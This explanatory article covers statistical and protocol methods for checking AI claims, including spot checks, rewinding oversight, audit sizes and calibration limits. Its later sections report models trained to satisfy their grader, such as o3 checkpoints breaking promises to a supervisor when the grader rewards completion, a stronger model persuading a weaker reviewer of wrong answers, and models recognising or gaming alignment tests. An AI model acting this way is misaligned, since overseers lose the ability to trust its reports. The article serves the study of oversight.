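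Matrix multiplication has such a check. To test whether a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the comparison exposes it at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with one direct multiplication by hand, for a person with the same total effort to spend:

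| Method | Accepts a false claim, at most | Accepts a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random checks met the targets of 5% and 90%. The team assumed, rather than measured, the human error rates behind these figures. A slightly easier multiplication would also have met both targets. If 10% of similar claims are wrong, a claim that passes five checks has at most a 0.4% chance of being wrong (3.26 / (3.26 + 820.1)), which would satisfy the company.

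Repeating the check can bring the chance of accepting a false product as close to zero as the verifier wants, because the verifier draws a new r each time and no false product can pass for every r. The checks can still miss errors made before they begin. If the organiser's records are wrong, or the formal claim differs from the one people care about, every check may pass.

The guarantee also disappears when one model questions another without prescribed checks. In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the answers of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one set of science questions, Haiku accepted without revision 7 of 47 wrong first answers (15%) and 101 of 151 right ones (67%). On a harder set, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32%) and 24 of 96 right ones (25%), so its approval there was no evidence that an answer was right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer,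 it persuaded Haiku in 6% to 9% of attempts.

### Rewinding the model

A person cannot make a human witness forget a question, but whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to check long computations that depend on many small judgements. Suppose a model has read a million customer complaints and reports that most of them concern billing. A person could judge any one complaint but not all of them. In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

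1. The model carries out the computation and produces a full record, including its answer to every small judgement. It stores the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the model's state without reading the record.
3. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the saved state, asks for another entry, and continues in this way.
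4. From these few entries, the verifier tests whether the record describes a correct computation that leads to the reported result.
5. The verifier picks some of the small judgements at random and compares the model's answers with a person's.

Restoring the model's state before each question prevents its answer from depending on the other questions. A dishonest model therefore cannot choose each entry in the record to fit the earlier questions, and the effect is the same as if it had written the record in advance.

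The last step works only if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share ε of the judgements change. If only 40% of the complaints concern billing, the model must misreport more than 10% of them to produce a majority. A random sample of 30 would then include at least one false judgement 96% of the time. In general, the number of judgements a person has to make depends on 1/ε, not on the size of the computation.

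Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model can always convince the verifier of a correct result, and that a dishonest model, however powerful, can convince it of a false one at most a third of the time. Ten independent repetitions reduce that chance to less than 1 in 59,000. The protocol does not rely on cryptography and, unlike debate, does not need an honest model.

The team tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only six pixels at a time made the small judgements, and the computation took a majority vote of up to 67 million of them. The verifier needed about 76 judgements to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as the direct run. Polling a random sample of judgements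 could also have estimated the majority, so the experiment is a test of speed. The protocol would matter more for computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the verifier does not restore. AI agents often work with files and web access, so a verifier would have to cut these off or restore them too. The small judgements must also be right, and a person who makes the same mistakes as the model will not notice them when checking the sample.

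Many important claims are not robust. For example, a program of several million lines is unsafe if one line contains a hidden fault, and a random sample of lines would almost certainly miss it.

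## How many checked claims an error rate needs

Reviewers, debates and random spot checks all miss some false claims, and an overseer can find out how many only by checking claims thoroughly. A short record without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate, because a system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 checks without an error.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each claim has the same probability p of being false and that errors are independent. The chance that n checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives

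upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single error makes the audit more than half as long again:

| Error rate to support | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A system that is good enough can still fail the audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without an error. The overseer should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of checks and fix that number in advance, because anyone who restarts the audit after each error will eventually get a run without errors.

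The rule that compares an error probability with a threshold uses the probability that the next claim is false, rather than the upper limit. If every error rate from 0 to 100% was equally probable before the audit, that probability is 1/(n + 2) after n checks that find no errors, or 0.33% after 299. Unlike the upper limit, this probability depends on the starting assumption, so it makes sense to report both.

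Claims from the same report often share data and code, so their errors are not independent. If errors within a report have a correlation of 0.1, 300 claims from three reports are equivalent to only about 28 independent ones, according to the formula Kohli used for panels of judges.

### Forty-nine right answers out of fifty

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations whose answers nobody could guess or look up. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had web access and could run programs, got 49 of the 50 calculations right at an average of under $3 each.

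The observed error rate is 2%, or one error in 50 problems, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. If the true rate were 0.05%, Astra would make one or more errors in 50 problems only 2.5% of the time. If it were 10.6%, Astra would make one or none only 2.5% of the time. Astra is clearly very good at such calculations, but the result is consistent with error rates that differ by a factor of about 200. The team also ran each agent only once. Without web access, Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems and wrongly rejected two of the other four as impossible.

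No model solved the one problem that Astra missed with web access. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depended on a loose reading of the wording. The audit was so small that leaving out this one problem would have made Astra's record 49 out of 49 and lowered the one-sided upper limit on its error rate from 9.1% to 5.9%.

At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When the team consulted the experts who had written them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

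The opposite mistake, in which a model's wrong answer matches a wrong reference answer, is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to recheck answers that match. Independent mistakes would hardly ever produce the same unguessable number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a model and a reference answer could share an error.

If auditors recognise only a fraction d of the false claims they check, a clean record over n checks supports an upper limit of about 3/(nd) on the error rate. With d at 80%, supporting a limit of 1% takes 373 clean checks instead of 299. Auditors may also mark correct claims as false. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect system will appear to be wrong 1% of the time, unless someone re-examines every disagreement, as Chandra's team did.

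### Confidence in individual claims

An average error rate gives every claim the same probability of being false. For an estimate specific to each answer, the model can state its confidence, or a program can calculate a confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tried the second approach with small models on mathematical word problems. The probability of the final answer was often close to 100% even when the answer was wrong, because a wrong answer can follow naturally from faulty reasoning. Combining the probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning was more informative. The team could then correct the confidences with a rising curve fitted to checked answers, and 50 of these were often enough.

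*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models, the newest from 2025, with their accuracy. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but one test showed both overconfidence and underconfidence. In that test, the models guessed the age at which an American of a given sex who had already reached a given age would die, and stated the chance that their guess was close enough. The true chance came from official life tables.

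| Required accuracy of the guess | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, a pattern psychologists also find in people. Reasoning models did much better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their confidence and the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. Newer models may be better still, but an overseer would have to check answers to find out.

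### Why rare errors make calibration hard to measure

Suppose a system states a 1% chance of error for every claim, and the overseer wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or 2%. In 100 checks, the expected number of errors is one if the rate is 1% and two if it is 2%. The overseer would find no errors 37% of the time at the lower rate and 13% of the time at the higher one, so the audit would settle little. In 1,000 checks, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, which are much easier to tell apart. If the system states a 0.1% chance of error, telling that rate from 0.2% equally well takes 10,000 checks.

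Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a general version of this. Let m be the number of checked answers and ε the error rate, so that the audit should find m × ε errors. When m × ε is well below 1, no method can reliably detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. Measuring miscalibration across all levels of confidence is harder still. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, even the best method has a typical error of

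(Lε/m)^(1/3)

L is the fastest rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change with confidence. With an error rate of 1%, 1,000 checks and L = 1, the formula gives 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the error rate. This value falls more slowly than the error rate as errors become rarer. Reducing it to the error rate takes about L/ε² checks, which for L = 1 is 10,000 at a 1% error rate and a million at 0.1%.

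Another of Wang's theorems shows that an audit with no checked answers cannot reliably estimate a model's calibration, however much computing it uses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence. In one possible world 99% of them are right, and in another only 60% are, but the answers, the confidences and the model's comments on its own work are identical in both. Any estimate of calibration based on them must also be the same in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

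Choosing which answers to check reduces the typical error to about √(ε/m), whatever the value of L, so the 2.2 percentage points in the example become 0.3. The auditor uses half the checks across all confidence levels to find where the system is overconfident or underconfident, and the other half where the direction is already clear. Knowing the direction matters because calibration error adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so random fluctuations do not cancel out. Even this method cannot measure errors so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain any.

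Wang's measurements are less conclusive than the theorems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, checking 2,000 answers gave an estimate of three models' calibration error to within about 0.9 percentage points, as the formula predicts. Wang also usually found no significant correlation between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap, but the published values imply that some of these correlations came from only three or four groups of answers, too few to show much.

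Wang's claim that the model rankings in 65% of MMLU's subjects are noise exaggerates how uncertain the rankings are. Wang compares differences in accuracy with the limit for calibration, but by Wang's own figures, calibration on MMLU is 4.7 times as hard to measure as accuracy.

The theorems also describe the worst case, in which confidence and accuracy can have almost any smooth relationship. Someone who can justify a stronger assumption can get a smaller error. For example, if the relationship follows a known formula with one unknown number, every checked answer helps to estimate that number, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Wang points out that access to a model's internals would help only by justifying an assumption of this kind.

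The theorem about unchecked answers also assumes that any combination of right and wrong answers is possible, which is not true if a model contradicts itself. The theorem does not rule out using a reviewer whose error rates are known from other claims. But those rates come from checked answers, and they help only if the reviewer performs equally well on the new claims.

### Guarantees for a system that can abstain

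Some uses do not require a probability for every claim, as long as few of the accepted claims are wrong. Conformal methods can guarantee this by letting the system abstain. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a basic version:

1. Have the model answer questions with known answers, and give each of its answers an uncertainty score.
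2. For each possible cut-off, count the answers with lower scores and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the 95% upper limit on the error rate, allowing for the errors found.
4. Choose the most permissive cut-off whose limit is within the tolerated rate, for example 10%.
5. On new questions, accept only the answers that score below the cut-off.

The procedure requires no theory of how the model works. Its main assumption is that the new questions are exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them all together before choosing which to check. With only 25 checked questions, the procedure would have to reject everything, because even 25 correct answers could not establish an error rate below 11%.

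Salem and colleagues tested what happens when this is false, using small models and 1,172 school science questions. The results for one model, Qwen3-4B, with a tolerated error rate of 10%, were:

| Difference between the checked and the new questions | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Half of the new questions are hard, instead of a third | 9.9% |
| The new prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% |
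| The checked questions are easy and the new ones hard | 23.3% |

With the larger share of hard questions, the average error rate stayed just within the limit, but the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. When another model's scores defined which questions were hard, it did so in 31% to 39% of trials, depending on the model tested.

Even with no difference between the questions, the error rate was too high in 11% of trials, although the method is meant to limit this to at most 5%. This is possibly because the procedure tries 100 cut-offs and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which raises the odds that an overly permissive one passes by chance.

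Separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions largely solved the problem, as did choosing a new cut-off for the new prompt. Both solutions require checked answers of the new kind. A stricter version of the method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with two of the models, and Salem and colleagues used the rule of three to conclude that its failure rate is at most about 0.6%. But the trials reshuffled the same 1,172 questions, so they were not independent.

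When the team randomly reversed 5% of the labels in the answer key, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 57%, and its errors became rarer. Mistakes in the key that match the model's own would have the opposite effect, because the method would count false answers as true.

### From claims people can check to claims they cannot

An audit of AI claims covers only claims that people can check, but the overseer wants to know about claims that they cannot check. Claims are often easy to check because they are short, clear and close to what people already know, and a model is probably also most likely to get such claims right. If the two groups differed only in how much checking would cost, the difference might not matter.

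Suppose uncheckable claims are wrong k times as often as audited ones. To support an error rate of at most p for the uncheckable claims, an overseer needs about 3k/p checks that find no errors. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 300 checks if k is 1 and 3,000 if k is 10. An overseer with 3,000 such checks can say that the 1% rate holds if k is at most 10, but cannot learn k by auditing more claims.

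Research on easy and hard questions suggests that k can be well above 1. Salem's cut-off, set on easy questions, led to more than twice the tolerated error rate on hard ones, and the models Michael's team tested were most overconfident when the task was hardest. Ma and colleagues found that corrections to confidence often transferred well from one dataset to another but poorly in reverse. An easy dataset contains few confident errors to learn from, so the checked problems should be about as hard as the new ones.

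Accuracy does not reliably carry over between easy and hard questions either. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions from six datasets by how thousands of models had performed on them. Training a model only on easy questions, or only on hard ones, did not consistently improve it across the full range of difficulty. This finding is about what models learn, not how well anyone can predict their errors, but it is a reason not to infer a model's performance on hard questions from its performance on easy ones.

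All this evidence comes from questions with known answers, because nobody could have scored answers to other questions. *UQ* (2025) presents a collection of unsolved questions and AI validators meant to reject false answers to them. Its developers had to test the validators on a substitute, Humanity's Last Exam, which is a set of very hard questions with known answers. They warn that the validators are often wrong and recommend using them to help human reviewers.

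There is also a mathematical limit on what a calibrated system can answer. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that judges whether computer programs will eventually halt. The system may abstain, but if it answers, its probability of saying "halts" must be within 25 percentage points of the program's actual probability of halting. They prove that any such system that always finishes running must abstain on at least one program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%.

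The program runs the system many times on the program's own code. If the system usually outputs "halts", the program runs forever. Otherwise, including when the system abstains, the program stops. The system can therefore stay calibrated only by abstaining.

The proof shows that no system can guarantee both calibration and an answer to every question that people could settle. It depends on programs built to refer to the system that judges them, so it does not imply that a system must be badly calibrated about biology or physics.

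### Narrowing the gap

Some claims that nobody can check today will become checkable later. If a model predicts the result of an experiment, the overseer can record an error probability now and compare it with the outcome, as astronomers could with validated planets. This test includes claims that were uncheckable when the model made them, but it is slow, and the claims that become checkable first are probably the easier ones. An audit also goes out of date. Wang estimates its useful life as the calibration error the overseer will tolerate divided by the rate at which calibration drifts. If calibration drifts by half a percentage point a month and the overseer tolerates two points, the audit lasts four months.

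Other claims can be checked only with a lot of work. Checking a few of them at random usually gives a better estimate of the error rate than checking many convenient ones, because a random sample includes hard claims in proportion to how common they are. Even so, the work can be impractical. To support the drug company's 0.5% limit directly, someone would have to redo the analysis behind 598 claims that had passed review and find no errors. At a week per claim, that would take more than eleven years.

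Estimating the prior and the reviewers' performance separately takes far fewer checked claims. If 10% of similar claims are wrong before review, the company needs reviewers who together pass no more than about 4.5% of false claims. A test in which they caught all 65 of 65 false claims would support that. The company would also have to audit the 10% estimate, but confirming a 10% rate takes far fewer checks than confirming a 0.5% rate.

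Planted problems can supply the false claims. They can be harder than any the overseer could solve, because someone who starts from the answer can write a question that is much harder to solve than to write. In the problem that Astra failed to solve, the writer knew the equation behind the curve, but the models were given only the curve. A programmer can also hide faults in several million lines of code and record where they are. If reviewers find all 65 planted faults, that is evidence about a claim nobody could check directly, namely that a program contains no hidden fault of the kinds people know how to plant.

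## When the system has learned to pass the check

Reviewers who catch 65 of 65 planted faults have shown that they can find faults planted by people, but they may do much worse against a system trained to get its work past them. An AI model may have learned from the same reviewer whose approval people later treat as evidence. This is the most fundamental difference between validating AI claims and validating planets. Looking for a binary star's secondary eclipse does not make the eclipse harder to find, so tests on known binaries remain a fair guide to new ones.

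### What a pass is worth after training

In the worked example, 10% of claims were wrong, and a reviewer passed every true claim and 20% of the false ones, so a claim that passed had a 2.2% probability of being wrong. Suppose the developer trains the system to produce claims that this reviewer passes, and the share of false claims that pass rises to 90%. Out of 1,000 claims, the reviewer now passes 900 true ones and 90 false ones, so the error probability is 90/990, or 9.1%. Nothing looks different to the reviewer, but a pass now barely lowers the error probability from the 10% prior.

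The rising pass rate could even look like good news. The reviewer used to pass 920 of every 1,000 claims and now passes 990, which is also what would happen if the system had become more truthful:

| Situation | False claims per 1,000 | False claims passed | All claims passed | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| False claims became more convincing | 100 | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |
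| False claims became rarer | 12.5 | 2.5 | 990 | 0.25% |

An overseer who assumed that the reviewer still caught 80% of false claims would use the last row. The drug company, with its threshold of 0.5%, would then accept the cholesterol claim even though the real error probability was 36 times the calculated one.

Training usually changes both how often a system is wrong and how convincing its errors are. If 90% of false claims pass the check, the system would have to cut its share of false claims from 10% to about 2.4% for a claim that passes to be as likely to be true as before.

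Exposing the problem requires testing the reviewer on false claims from the newly trained system, which people have to find by checking that system's claims in full. Retesting on the old false claims would not expose it, because the reviewer has not changed and would still pass 20% of them.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a system keeps drafting answers to each question until the reviewer approves one. Its drafts are always right for 90% of questions and always wrong for the other 10%, and each wrong draft has an independent 20% chance of approval. For a question in that 10%, the chance that the reviewer has approved a wrong answer within n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

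| Attempts allowed | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer | Error probability of an approved answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 67% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.0% |

Ten attempts do almost as much damage as the training did, because the errors are concentrated in questions that the system cannot answer. If every answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of the question, the first approved answer would still be wrong only 2.2% of the time, however many attempts came before it.

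Selection is a milder problem than training because it can only choose among errors the system already makes, while training can make those errors more convincing. An overseer who knows the number of attempts can also allow for them, so that number should be recorded with the claim. Kepler's search also selected the most planet-like signals, but the search did not change the noise, so altered data could still give a fair estimate of the false alarms.

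AI also makes it easy for data analysts to try many versions of an analysis and report the most favourable. Hullman cites a mathematical model by Fishman and Sekeres, who argue that the 50 or so robustness checks in a typical economics paper are no longer enough. Keeping false findings as rare as before would require about 7,000. Hullman doubts that this would make research more rigorous, since nobody has a good theory of how to interpret so many results.

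### How training spreads a trait that nobody wanted

In reinforcement learning, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Any trait that tends to go with high scores can also become more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this process:

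Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is the amount of some trait in an answer, and Δz̄ is the change in its average.
- w is how strongly training favours the answer, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to be favoured.
- The last term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait as the model learns from an answer.

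Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound cautious, and both kinds are right equally often. A grader passes 95% of the confident answers and 85% of the cautious ones. If training simply makes the model imitate the answers that passed, the covariance is 0.025 and the average of w is 0.9, so the share of confident answers rises by 2.8 percentage points in the first round. After 20 rounds, 90% of the answers sound confident, but the model is no more accurate than when it started.

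*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a real model during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity. Initially, one feature was correlated with correct answers, one with incorrect answers, and one with neither. The equation accurately described how the features changed over training. A feature's initial correlation with the reward indicated whether the feature would strengthen or weaken, but not by how much, partly because the correlation could change during training.

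Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. They use it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) to measure the pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait and not just its symptoms. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

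Seeking reward is such a strategy. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every task, unlike a trick that suits only one. *Physics of RL* makes the same argument with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. Developers usually add variety to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, so this would be an unwelcome side effect. How strong the effect is in the largest models has to be measured.

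### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Make two copies of the model.
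2. Train one copy on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, which describe a grader that prefers one behaviour and users or developers who prefer the opposite.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is a reward-seeker on those tasks. The documents have to say that the parties' preferences conflict. In early experiments where they didn't, models read what one party wanted and inferred that the others wanted the same, so nobody could tell whose preference a model was acting on.

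The team first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. They then applied it to checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete the work.

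| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column shows how a check can mislead. An overseer who tested the model only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep 76% of its promises early in training and 91% later. The model would have seemed to become more honest, although it had become much more willing to break a promise when it thought the grader would approve.

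The team tested checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks, using choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

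Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a reward-seeker does not necessarily cheat. A model might notice a way to cheat on a test but do the work properly because it expects the grader to catch cheating. Its correct work would then be weak evidence about what it would do without a grader.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal this motive. On tasks designed to bring it out, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

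These results do not show that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. They cover particular tasks, mostly in programming, and the o3 checkpoints had not been through the safety training that a released model receives. The documents may also have favoured one party in a way the team did not notice. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount and kind of training may explain the difference. An overseer therefore cannot know in advance whether a model has adapted to its grader.

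### Signals that change what people submit

People adapt to checks too. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Someone who cares about quality but can reward only its visible signs should expect others to put more effort into those signs and less into everything else. Hullman applies this to AI systems that screen scientific papers. If screening rewards analyses registered in advance and results that hold up under small changes, researchers will spend more time on those and may spend less on improving theory or checking whether a result applies outside the study.

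Hullman distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity checks test whether a paper meets minimum requirements, such as real references and results that the authors' code can reproduce, and she considers current AI well suited to them. Other checks use supposed signs of good research to rank or reject papers, and she thinks their developers often have too little justification for this. Of 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation that she surveyed, 23 linked machine-detectable signals to research quality.

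Even an integrity check becomes less informative when authors prepare for it. Invented references make a paper suspect, so before authors used link checkers, a full set of working links was some evidence of care. Once software repairs every link before submission, careless papers have working links too. The check still does some good, because the references now exist, but it no longer helps much to identify careless papers.

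Incentives can also change the prior. If an easy check attracts many more poor submissions and the share of false claims rises from 10% to 30%, the probability that a claim that passes is false rises from 2.2% to 7.9%, even though the reviewer catches the same share of false claims as before. Hullman describes a possible spiral in which a surge in submissions makes overworked human reviewers less consistent, which encourages people to submit more weak papers.

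She argues that authors can game any AI reviewer, because no fixed set of signs identifies good science. She wants developers to state in advance how each signal should affect a decision and how authors are likely to respond. An overseer would then know which assumption to recheck first, although authors could still game the reviewer.

### Judging a claim from outside

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Nobody can check this claim directly. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

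Anthropic supports this with a chain of eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It bases the latter on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models and the results of its alignment tests. Another claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. Astronomers make the same assumption about their list of false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than it believes.

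METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring seemed weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

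This is a sensible way to weigh the evidence. If a misaligned model would pass the alignment tests almost as often as an aligned one, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is only weak evidence of alignment. Evidence that a model lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe does not depend on its aims in the same way. But a model could hide some of its skill during a test, and the argument that it lacks the skill gets weaker as models become more capable.

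Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions during the process.

METR had relied on other kinds of evidence earlier in the year. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026), partly because the public had used the model for several weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use is harder to prepare for than a known test, but a model that acted on an aim only in rare circumstances could have produced the same record. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR accepted the conclusion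 because of evidence that had since appeared elsewhere.

In November, METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

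Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks companies' claims about risk are still too vague for anyone to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that others can judge the investigators as well as the company. But published details of a test may help a later model recognise it, or end up in that model's training data.

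### Keeping a check informative

Some checks stay reliable however much the system trains against them. An invalid proof will not pass in Lean, and a false matrix product has at most an even chance of passing one random check. Most reviewers come with no such guarantee, so the overseer has to limit what the system can learn about them.

One remedy is to keep some checks out of training. In the example, 90 false claims now pass the first reviewer. If a second reviewer, whose verdicts played no part in training, still catches 80% of them, 18 remain and the error probability falls to 2.0%. But a claim that convinces one reviewer may also convince another, especially if they share a blind spot. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the 90, 63 remain and the error probability is 6.5%.

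A separate check can also lose its value gradually. If developers test ten versions of a model and release the one that does best, they select for success on that check even though no version was trained on it. A reward-seeker might also try to satisfy any grader it recognises, including one it never encountered in training. Developers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to look for this tendency, but if they trained models to do well on it, it would become another check that models learn to pass.

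Unannounced random audits avoid the problem of models that recognise tests. The system makes its claims during ordinary work, and the overseer later chooses some at random to check thoroughly. In the example, an audit of 100 claims that had passed review would find, on average, two errors before the training and about nine after it. An overseer would usually notice that increase, but would need many more checks to establish that an error rate was very low.

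Audits might also discourage false claims. Suppose a reward-seeking model gains g from a false claim that nobody exposes and loses L from one that an audit exposes. If auditors check a share a of claims and recognise every false one, a false claim does not pay when

aL > (1 − a)g

If they check 2% of claims, the loss has to be more than 49 times the gain. For claims that nobody can check, a is zero and no penalty is large enough. A model that could recognise such claims might be truthful only where an audit was possible, and the audits would find nothing wrong.

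The overseer should also make fresh estimates for each version of the system. Between two o3 checkpoints from a single training run, the effect of the grader's supposed preference on the rate of broken promises grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A rate measured on the first checkpoint would have been badly wrong for the second. But fresh estimates take time. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's July models more than three months after the date the report covered.

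Until a new estimate is ready, an overseer can cautiously assume that the reviewer passes every false claim. If the reviewer also passes every true claim, its approval provides no information, and the error probability equals the prior, which is 10% in the example. That figure is cautious enough only if the new version makes false claims no more often than the old one, and checking this requires another audit.
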